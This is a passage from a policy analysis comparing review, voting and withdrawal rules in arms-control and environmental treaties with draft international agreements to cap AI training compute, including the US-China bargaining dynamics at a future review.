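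But the remaining text includes some of the hardest questions. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep their right to refuse a sale. The group has only five days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, and any party can block the whole text. A procedural dispute alone can use up that much time. In December 2025 the parties' annual meeting could not adopt a programme of work (UNODA, 2025), so delegates never discussed substance. CBW Events reports that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia's position in the dispute.

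The five-year cycle makes failure more damaging. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, warned that if the 2027 review conference only starts a new process, the parties may have to wait until the next conference, in 2032, to put the results into effect, CBW Events reports. Bencini fears that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether to move the work to another treaty, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

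### Chemical weapons: compliance without agreed reviews

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent body of inspectors, who watched its members destroy every chemical weapon they had declared, the last of them in the United States in July 2023. The review conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed report, largely because of disputes over chemical attacks in Syria, but the inspections continued. Members can also decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. At a special session in June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let the inspectors' organisation identify who was responsible for such attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Members have also kept up with technology, though slowly. In 2019, the year after an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, they added that family of chemicals to the treaty's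 lists. They did not have to wait for a review conference because the treaty has a simplified procedure for changing those lists.

### How early reviews banned a weapon

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which governments attach protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. It originally had no regular reviews, but any party could ask for one if none had taken place within ten years. France asked for one, and delegates met in Vienna in 1995. They adopted a new protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. They also called for more frequent reviews and suggested one every five years, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

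The parties then tightened the rules on mines in 1996, extended the convention to civil wars in 2001, and added a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003. They have not agreed on a new protocol since.

Blinding lasers were an easy case because no army depended on them, and the United States had changed its policy shortly before the ban. But many armies used mines, so the 1996 rules on them were weak. Canada and other dissatisfied governments then negotiated a complete ban outside the convention, and 122 states signed that treaty in 1997. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in the same way in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

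A frustrated majority can therefore negotiate a separate treaty, but without binding the states with the most weapons. Such a treaty can still discourage other countries from using a weapon, at least while they feel safe. Five European members of the mine ban, all neighbours of Russia, left it in the winter of 2025–26.

### The autonomous weapons decision of November 2026

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. Parties to the convention have discussed them since 2014. At the 2021 review conference, for the first time, a majority of the 125 members wanted limits, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The conference ended with a vague statement about considering possible measures, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren't science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*.

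The annual meetings that followed achieved little. In 2023 and 2024 Russia objected to the presence of observers, so delegates had to meet informally, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024) recounts. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

Meanwhile, a group of government experts was working on the possible elements of an agreement, and it finished on 5 September 2026. Its report described what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirmed that human judgment and control are necessary to comply with international law, and proposed restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

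The experts also worked by consensus, so opponents could weaken the report before the review conference began. Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether people can predict and explain what a system does. They also narrowed its scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It counted 76 states in favour of a binding treaty, including a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128).

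In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China abstained, in keeping with what one French researcher called its "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same morning. Russia objected to letting observers take part, including the European Union and campaign groups, which stopped the conference from adopting an agenda. Six hours later its president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, was still looking for a solution, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

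Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted those rules within a year. The United States, by contrast, proposed a five-year process that would produce a non-binding document.

About 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters.

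Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed that the experts should "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view the outcome less favourably, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Meyer, who also represented Brazil at these talks, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

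The result is closer to a compromise than some of its critics acknowledge. The opponents accepted two years instead of five and left open the possibility of a treaty, which the American proposal would have ruled out. The experts' task has also changed from listing the elements of an instrument to writing one. But the opponents gave up little by making these concessions, because they can object again in 2028.

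Delay also helps the states that are furthest ahead with a new technology, because the existing rules continue when parties do not agree. The convention has no protocol on autonomous weapons, so governments remain free to develop and deploy them, subject to the general law of armed conflict. A consensus rule therefore favours the leading states, and they gain more the faster the technology moves.

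Governments had set up reviews to examine how countries were applying the convention and its existing protocols. The Turkish broadcaster Anews reports that procedural disagreements also prevented the conference from doing this formally. The conference did not assess compliance with the rules on mines or incendiary weapons, which have been in force for decades. Nakamitsu particularly regretted the lack of a review because conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing.

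The review date still made some difference. The experts had to finish their report in time for it, the seven governments timed their proposal for it, and Guterres had set 2026 as his deadline. Without a conference in November, the decision would have been left to an annual meeting like the one that lasted half an hour. Supporters could still take the issue to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. They have enough votes to pass a resolution, but it cannot bind the five countries that opposed it, and those countries could ignore any resulting treaty.

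### How the Montreal Protocol turns science into limits

Delegates at Montreal Protocol meetings start from an independent account of the problem. The parties must convene panels of experts at least a year before each scheduled assessment, the first of which was in 1990. There are now three panels. One measures the ozone layer and the gases that damage it. Another studies the effects on health and the environment, such as skin cancer and crop damage. The third, whose members include engineers from industry, works out which uses of a chemical have substitutes, what these cost and how soon companies could switch.

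A government uses the panels' findings to propose an adjustment, such as an earlier deadline for ending production of a chemical. The panels do not set limits themselves. Delegates already know from the panels when they meet roughly how a given deadline would affect the ozone layer and whether industry could meet it, so they have less room to argue about facts.

If delegates cannot reach consensus, they can vote. Suppose 140 countries vote on an adjustment, 100 of them developing and 40 developed. To pass, it needs 94 votes (two-thirds), including at least 51 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. The developing countries could supply all 94 votes, but the adjustment would still fail without 21 developed countries. If all 40 developed countries voted for it, they would need 54 developing countries to join them.

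This rule came from a renegotiation. The original 1987 treaty required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced that condition with the two separate majorities.

Governments can more easily accept the risk of being outvoted because the procedure is narrow and the parties can allow exceptions for essential uses, as they did for asthma inhalers.

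The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, but the option to vote probably still influences them. Under a pure consensus rule, a government can keep the old limits by objecting. If others can outvote it, it risks being bound by the new limits without winning any concessions, so it has a reason to settle for terms it can accept.

The table shows how quickly the limits for developed countries changed.

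| Chemicals | Agreed in 1987 | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five original CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans | Halve by 1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |

Developing countries later accepted earlier dates too. In 2007 the parties moved those countries' freeze on HCFCs from 2016 to 2013, and the end of most uses from 2040 to 2030.

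Amendments are slower. It took about fifteen years for every party to ratify the one agreed in Beijing in 1999. The parties needed another in 2016 to add HFCs, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer.

### Money, trade and measurement

The adjustment procedure made quick changes possible, but governments also had strong reasons to want them, which a vote could not have created. Soon after governments signed the treaty, scientists established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them, and companies with substitutes to sell could gain from an early ban. If autonomous weapons had a cheap and equally effective substitute, consensus on them would be much easier too.

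Trade rules put countries that stayed out of the treaty at a disadvantage. Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the treaty also provided for bans on importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from those countries. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer suppliers and customers.

Poorer countries needed money as well. China and India refused to join until rich countries promised to help pay for the switch. The London meeting of 1990 created a fund for this, and both countries then joined. The fund has since paid out billions of dollars for measures such as converting factories.

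The fund also gives developing countries leverage. Donors must agree on a new contribution every three years, and the treaty acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on this help. When those countries accepted earlier dates for HCFCs in 2007, the parties agreed that funding would be "stable and sufficient". This is better evidence that reviews help weaker states than anything in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record, because developing countries received money. They could refuse limits that rich countries wanted, and their growing use of the chemicals could have undone the cuts made elsewhere.

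Money also helped with a serious case of non-compliance. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. A penalty alone might have led Russia to leave the agreement.

Independent measurement matters because national reports can be wrong. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production and no review conference had found the problem. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

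The parties to the Montreal Protocol have ended about 99 per cent of the production and use of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. This success does not show that the same procedure would work for biological weapons. The Protocol had an easier task because ozone-depleting chemicals can be detected by sampling the air from another country, while a secret germ weapons programme cannot.

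### Paris: deadlines without enforcement

The Paris Agreement is a test of how well regular reviews work with little enforcement. Every five years, each country must submit a new climate target, which it chooses itself. The parties also assess their collective progress every five years, and first did so in 2023. A committee oversees compliance, but the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

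Fewer than one in ten of the about 195 parties submitted their climate targets for 2035 by the legal deadline of 10 February 2025. The UN climate secretariat had counted 64 submissions by the end of September and 113 by the opening of the annual climate summit in November. The approaching summit, where leaders would have to answer questions in public, seems to have prompted more submissions than the deadline did.

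The targets are still too weak to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, which would take a cut in global emissions of about 60 per cent from the 2019 level by 2035. In November 2025 the secretariat estimated that the targets would achieve a cut of about 12 per cent. The United States submitted its target on time in December 2024 but left the agreement in January 2026 under a new president.

Some improvement followed the start of the cycle, since projections of future warming are lower than they were in 2015. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain part of that, and researchers cannot easily separate their effect from the treaty's. At best, the cycle gives governments a regular occasion to raise their targets, but it cannot make them raise those targets or meet them.

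### How much the date itself contributes

Across these treaties, the best evidence of improved compliance comes from cases where governments received help or outsiders checked what was happening. Donors paid for Russia's factories to close, scientists caught the illegal CFC producers, and inspectors watched governments destroy chemical weapons. Reporting without checks has improved compliance much less. Training can raise the number of reports, as it probably did for the biological treaty, but someone has to read them and be able to check their contents.

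The decision rule affects whether parties can update a treaty more than whether they comply with it. The Montreal Protocol's parties moved faster than those of the weapons treaties partly because no single country could block them. But countries accept such a rule only if they expect the results to be tolerable. The United States rejected an inspection protocol for biological weapons even though it had a veto at every stage, so it would hardly have joined a treaty that let other countries impose one. A voting rule is probably easiest to agree on when it covers a narrow technical matter and gives each main group of countries a way to block the others.

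The review date contributes less than any of these, but it has some effect. It forced the Montreal Protocol's parties to commission a scientific assessment before 1990, when some might have preferred to wait, and it put autonomous weapons before a full conference in 2026. Yet many of the most useful decisions came outside the review schedule. The Montreal parties could adjust their limits at any annual meeting, which let them tighten the limits again in 1992, two years after their first assessment. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention leave their main decisions to conferences about five years apart, so they may have to wait until 2032 for measures they fail to settle in 2027.

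## What AI treaty drafts and existing AI arrangements say about review

By December 2026 governments had agreed to discuss the most advanced AI systems but had not agreed to limit them. Several researchers have drafted treaties that would set limits. Most of the drafts borrow clauses from arms control agreements, but they differ on who could change the limits and what should happen if the parties cannot agree.

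### Talks without limits

When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They set it up at a summit in Washington in September and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026", but neither gave a schedule for later meetings.

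Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the US-China AI incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). He said the two governments would then have to agree on when to warn each other, for example when an AI agent breaks into websites in the other country.

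Neither leader seems to have wanted more than this. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of 17 November, the talks were still due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

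If the dialogue stopped, both countries would lose a source of warnings but would go on developing AI as they do now, because the dialogue does not limit either of them. A government that wants limits therefore gains little bargaining power by threatening to stop talking.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights, has gone further by producing a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap the power of AI systems.

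The convention requires its parties to consult periodically but sets no interval. Their conference meets when the Council's secretary general thinks it necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers requests it. The conference can propose an amendment, but the Committee of Ministers must approve it and every party must accept it, so a single government can block any change.

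The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in the same month. The compact is a set of political commitments, including one to create an independent scientific panel on AI. The Assembly plans to review it during the session that opens in September 2027. That review could produce new commitments, but its failure would not change any government's legal duties. The experts on autonomous weapons have until 2028 to draft an instrument, which may not be binding either.

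### Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty that the United States and China would lead. They doubt that governments would accept it yet, so they also describe a gradual path towards it. Communication channels come early, followed by yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and later by binding limits.

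The draft's main control is a compute threshold, a limit on how many computing operations developers may use to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

A fixed threshold becomes looser over time because developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years after signing would produce a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at signing. That is well above the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and provides ways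 to lower the threshold if methods improve anyway.

The agreement's Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and would act by unanimous consensus, a rule that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats. A technical body could change definitions and thresholds, but either country could veto the change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either country could therefore restore the old threshold by withholding its approval.

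Both members of the Council must actively support any amendment to the articles themselves. Other parties may suggest amendments, which the Council can ignore. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that such revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article does not require support from anyone outside the Council.

The Council would also invite all parties to a review conference three years after the agreement took effect, and every three years after that. The draft copies the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but shortens the interval because AI changes quickly, and its drafters think even three years may prove too long. The conference could assess the agreement but not alter it, so for every country except the United States and China, it would be a chance to raise complaints.

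*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. Its drafters present it as an illustration and say they are not experts in international law. The draft has the same three-year reviews but distributes power very differently.

Under *Article III* of the annotated treaty, the Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, but no veto, and the other ten members are elected. The Council tries for consensus on changes to definitions and thresholds, but after 24 hours a majority of those voting can decide. That takes eight votes if all 15 members vote, or six if only the minimum of ten attend. The United States and China could both vote against a lower threshold and still be bound by it. Under *Article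 IV*, a two-thirds vote can also exempt particular activities from the training limits. All the parties meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set overall policy and elect members of the Council.

Amendments are much harder. Article XIV lets any party propose one, but a third of the parties must agree to consider it, and a single vote against it defeats it. If the Council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This keeps a government's slow response from blocking the amendment, but even the smallest member can still block it by objecting.

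Under the agreement between states that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China could not be outvoted on any decision, but every other party could. The annotated treaty lets a majority set thresholds over any country's objection, but any country can block an amendment. Its rule for thresholds resembles the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure and would probably keep up with technology better. But the United States, which rejected inspections for biological weapons, would be unlikely to let a majority set limits on its AI companies. Scher and colleagues say they designed their council to reflect which countries matter most and to limit how many must agree to a change.

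The two texts have nearly the same terms on duration and withdrawal. Both have unlimited duration and a supreme-interests clause with 12 months' notice. During that year, under *Article XV* of the annotated treaty, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous systems. It must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still act against it, including through sabotage and military strikes, if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

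These terms go well beyond the older treaties they are modelled on. A state that leaves the NPT does not have to surrender its reactors. But a government determined to leave may refuse to give up its chips, and using force against the United States or China would risk a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave these out of the draft.

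### A yearly review and a safety trigger

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) also starts with a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, but has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. If the computing needed for a given model falls threefold each year, the cap in effect loosens by a factor of three between annual meetings, compared with 27 under a three-year cycle. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators should revise thresholds every couple of months, which would reduce the factor to about 1.2.

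But frequent meetings help only if the parties can act on what they learn, and Miotti's draft gives them no voting rule for changing the threshold. It leaves changes to a future international agency, which could also lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create the agency, and like the NPT's promise of disarmament talks, this one has no deadline. If the talks failed, the parties could meet every year without any agreed way to change the threshold. Any party could leave on six months' notice under a supreme-interests clause.

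The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues relies on a trigger instead of a date. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would choose a compute threshold and revise it as needed. Developers could train models above the threshold but would have to let the institutes examine them during development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to stop its development.

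This avoids guessing in advance when AI will become dangerous. It also relies more on the tests, which cannot yet show that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify that a model is safe.

The proposal also leaves unclear whether development would continue if the institutes were unsure about a model's risk. In one sentence, they "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which suggests that doubt would stop development. In the next, development pauses if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that doubt would not be enough to stop it. The Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, uses the second version in its summary. Because evidence about advanced models is often inconclusive, the choice of version could decide most cases.

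The proposal also does not explain what would happen if an American institute and a Chinese one disagreed. They might have different evidence, since each may get full access only to models from its own country. The recommendations do not set a duration, a review date or a notice period, so governments would have to negotiate all three.

### Finke's conditions for lifting limits

These drafts explain how limits would begin in much more detail than how they would end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their proposed limits once researchers agree that methods for controlling superintelligence work and have succeeded for years, but they leave the details open. Finke examines how limits might end, assuming that NATO members and China have capped the computing used for training, that some countries outside the agreement can still develop AI, and that the main penalty for cheating is a damaged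 reputation.

He calls any event that raises the cap a relaxation condition, and judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether each state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
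- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

This is also his order of importance, because he assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and would also expect large economic benefits from developing it safely. If they were less worried, they would give less weight to accuracy and more to the other criteria. Finke grades seven kinds of condition as follows.

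| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |
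| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

(Finke's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, while his table rates it as medium.)

Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. It covers technical safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. A council of experts might decide when progress was sufficient, but governments might disagree with its judgment or resent its power. A technical test would be more objective but could be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

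The grades for an absence of incidents look too high. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. The high grade for verifiability is hard to defend, because anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident, and it is often unclear whether the AI or its user was to blame. A period without incidents would also provide little evidence about more powerful models that nobody had yet been allowed to train.

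A global development project would be easy to verify, but governments might never create one. If the cap could be lifted only after a particular country joined, that country could keep it in place by staying out.

Finke recommends defining adequate preparedness later, because nobody can define it yet. His model is the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer before they agreed on limits. But he argues that AI moves too fast for that order, so the limits should come first and the conditions for relaxing them later. Experience under the limits might also show how they affect safety research.

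### Five years, perhaps two more, and four months' notice

Finke proposes a five-year cap. During that time, a new organisation would suggest conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The signatories would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

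Finke does not state what happens if the signatories agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, but the implication is that the cap would expire. He puts accuracy first and gives a fixed time limit a low grade for it, yet under his plan a deadlock would remove the cap however dangerous AI was at the time. A government that wanted to resume development could cause a deadlock by rejecting every proposal. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories might be allowed to approve the conditions, which would make deadlock less likely but could lead the outvoted states to leave.

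He has a reasonable argument for taking that risk. Governments' views on AI may change quickly, and they may refuse to sign a treaty they cannot easily leave. Scher and colleagues worry more about an agreement ending too soon. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be long enough, so they prefer an agreement that could last for decades if necessary.

Finke himself identifies another problem with a fixed term. If developers are confident that governments will not renew the cap, they can spend its last years preparing to exceed it. American diplomats made a similar argument against an end date for the NPT in 1967.

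The concern is well founded because Finke's cap covers training, so companies could keep building data centres to run existing models and switch them to training the day the cap expired. They could also keep improving their methods. If the computing needed for a given model fell threefold each year, a training run after five years could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computing at the start. The danger would therefore rise during the agreement and then jump when it ended. Inspectors could see the data centres, but could not easily tell whether a company had built them to serve current customers or to train new models once the cap expired.

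Preparation would also make renewal less likely, since companies that had paid for extra capacity would lobby to use it. Finke suggests extending the limits to cover preparations, but admits that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. A permanent treaty would reduce the problem, because companies would have no date to plan for and less reason to expect the investment to pay off. They might still keep capacity ready in case their government withdrew.

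Finke would let signatories withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could stay ahead if a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up and started to build a data centre. He chose four months because the fastest such project so far took about that long. If no outsider could catch up, he would drop the withdrawal clause altogether, partly because he considers the Washington Naval Treaty relatively successful. But that treaty also had a withdrawal clause, which Japan used to end it.

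Four months would also give the departing state enough time to build a data centre, so it could start a banned training run as soon as the notice period ended. MIRI's draft sets 12 months to give the other parties time to disarm the departing state. That would suit governments that mainly feared one another, but if they mainly feared being overtaken by an outsider, Finke's shorter period would suit them better.

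### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement or draft | Review | If the parties do not agree | Who can change the limits | Notice to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue (2026) | No schedule after November 2026 | No limits apply | There are none | None stated |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Periodic, with no set interval | Continues | No compute limits; every party must accept an amendment | About three months |
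| Scher and colleagues | Every three years | Continues, with existing limits | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | 12 months |
| MIRI's annotated treaty | Every three years, plus yearly meetings | Continues, with existing limits | Technical staff, with a majority of the 15-member council | 12 months |
| Miotti | At least yearly | Continues, with existing limits | A future agency | Six months |
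| Scholefield and colleagues | No set date; safety findings trigger a pause | Unclear | AI safety institutes | None stated |
| Finke | After five years, with a possible two-year extension | Expires (implied) | The signatories, using conditions a new organisation proposes | Four months |

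## Who would gain at the review of an AI agreement, and how drafting could change that

Each country's bargaining power at the review of a US-China limit on AI training would depend on how its outside option had changed since signing. That change would depend on what the agreement restricted and what it still allowed. American companies lead China's in AI, but this lead alone would not determine who gained.

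### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of what AI models can do. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Estimates from late 2026 disagree about how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models scored 3 per cent below American ones after a DeepSeek release in September, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that on another index in November, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. It adds that the gap could widen to nine months, because Chinese companies are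 finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to train their models on the outputs of American ones. Test scores are a poor guide to how many months one country is behind the other, since a small difference near the top of a test can take months to close.

*Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that Anthropic, an American AI company, puts its own lead over the main Chinese developers at six to 12 months. In September 2026, President Trump put the American lead at one to two years. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

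### Who would be rising under a freeze?

A country's lead at signing can shrink before the review. As in the earlier bargaining example, the rising side would gain more at the review if the agreement expired than if it continued.

If the initial limit were above what Chinese companies can do now, they could keep improving until they reached it while American companies stood still, and a seven-month lead might disappear in seven months. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would stop companies in both countries at once, because they already train above it. Even so, Scher and colleagues, who propose that limit, concede that their agreement would give up the American lead.

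Chips are the main reason to expect the United States to gain during a freeze. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot turn it into computing power without the chips. In testimony to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) likewise called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If a treaty capped training but let both countries keep buying chips, American companies would probably reach the review with more computing power ready to use.

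A long freeze could reverse this. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and five years would give Chinese chipmakers time to improve. If they succeeded, China's electricity supply would become an advantage. China would also probably ask the United States to lift its export controls in return for signing, and lifting them would speed up the reversal.

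Better algorithms would probably help the United States too, at least at first. A cap on training leaves companies free to look for ways to get more out of each operation, and American companies have far more people to do this. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. American companies also have better models to help with the research. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does part of the research, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But ideas spread between countries more easily than chips do, so a lead in algorithms might not last until a review several years away.

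Secret work could outweigh both, because a country that had hidden a large training project would arrive at the review with an outside option its partner knew nothing about. Nobody can say in advance which country would hide such a project better. Suspicion alone could weaken the agreement, since a government that believes its rival is cheating has less reason to keep it. Qian finds that many Americans already suspect China of having some advantage that tests do not measure, and China cannot see the unreleased models inside American companies.

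### The three views applied

This uncertainty somewhat supports Koremenos's argument that renegotiation works as insurance. If neither government knew whether chips, algorithms or secrecy would matter most, both might refuse a permanent limit but accept one they could revisit in a few years.

Their public statements, however, suggest that each fears a freeze would favour the other. Trump had already ruled out limits before his September summit with Xi Jinping, where Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that month that companies slow down, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the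 Hardest Test*. If both governments expect to lose ground, both will ask for compensation, and the gains from an agreement may be too small to satisfy them.

If chips turned out to matter most, an agreement that expired would let the United States extract concessions, as the second view predicts. But China would still have some bargaining power, because it could withhold its own restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. China's bargaining power would grow if the American lead shrank.

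Other countries would also have bargaining power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands play roles in the chip industry that nobody else can currently fill. The United States and China would need Taiwan and the Netherlands to help track new chips. Neither may be able to use this leverage very far, especially Taiwan, which relies on American support against China.

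### What neither country could quickly undo

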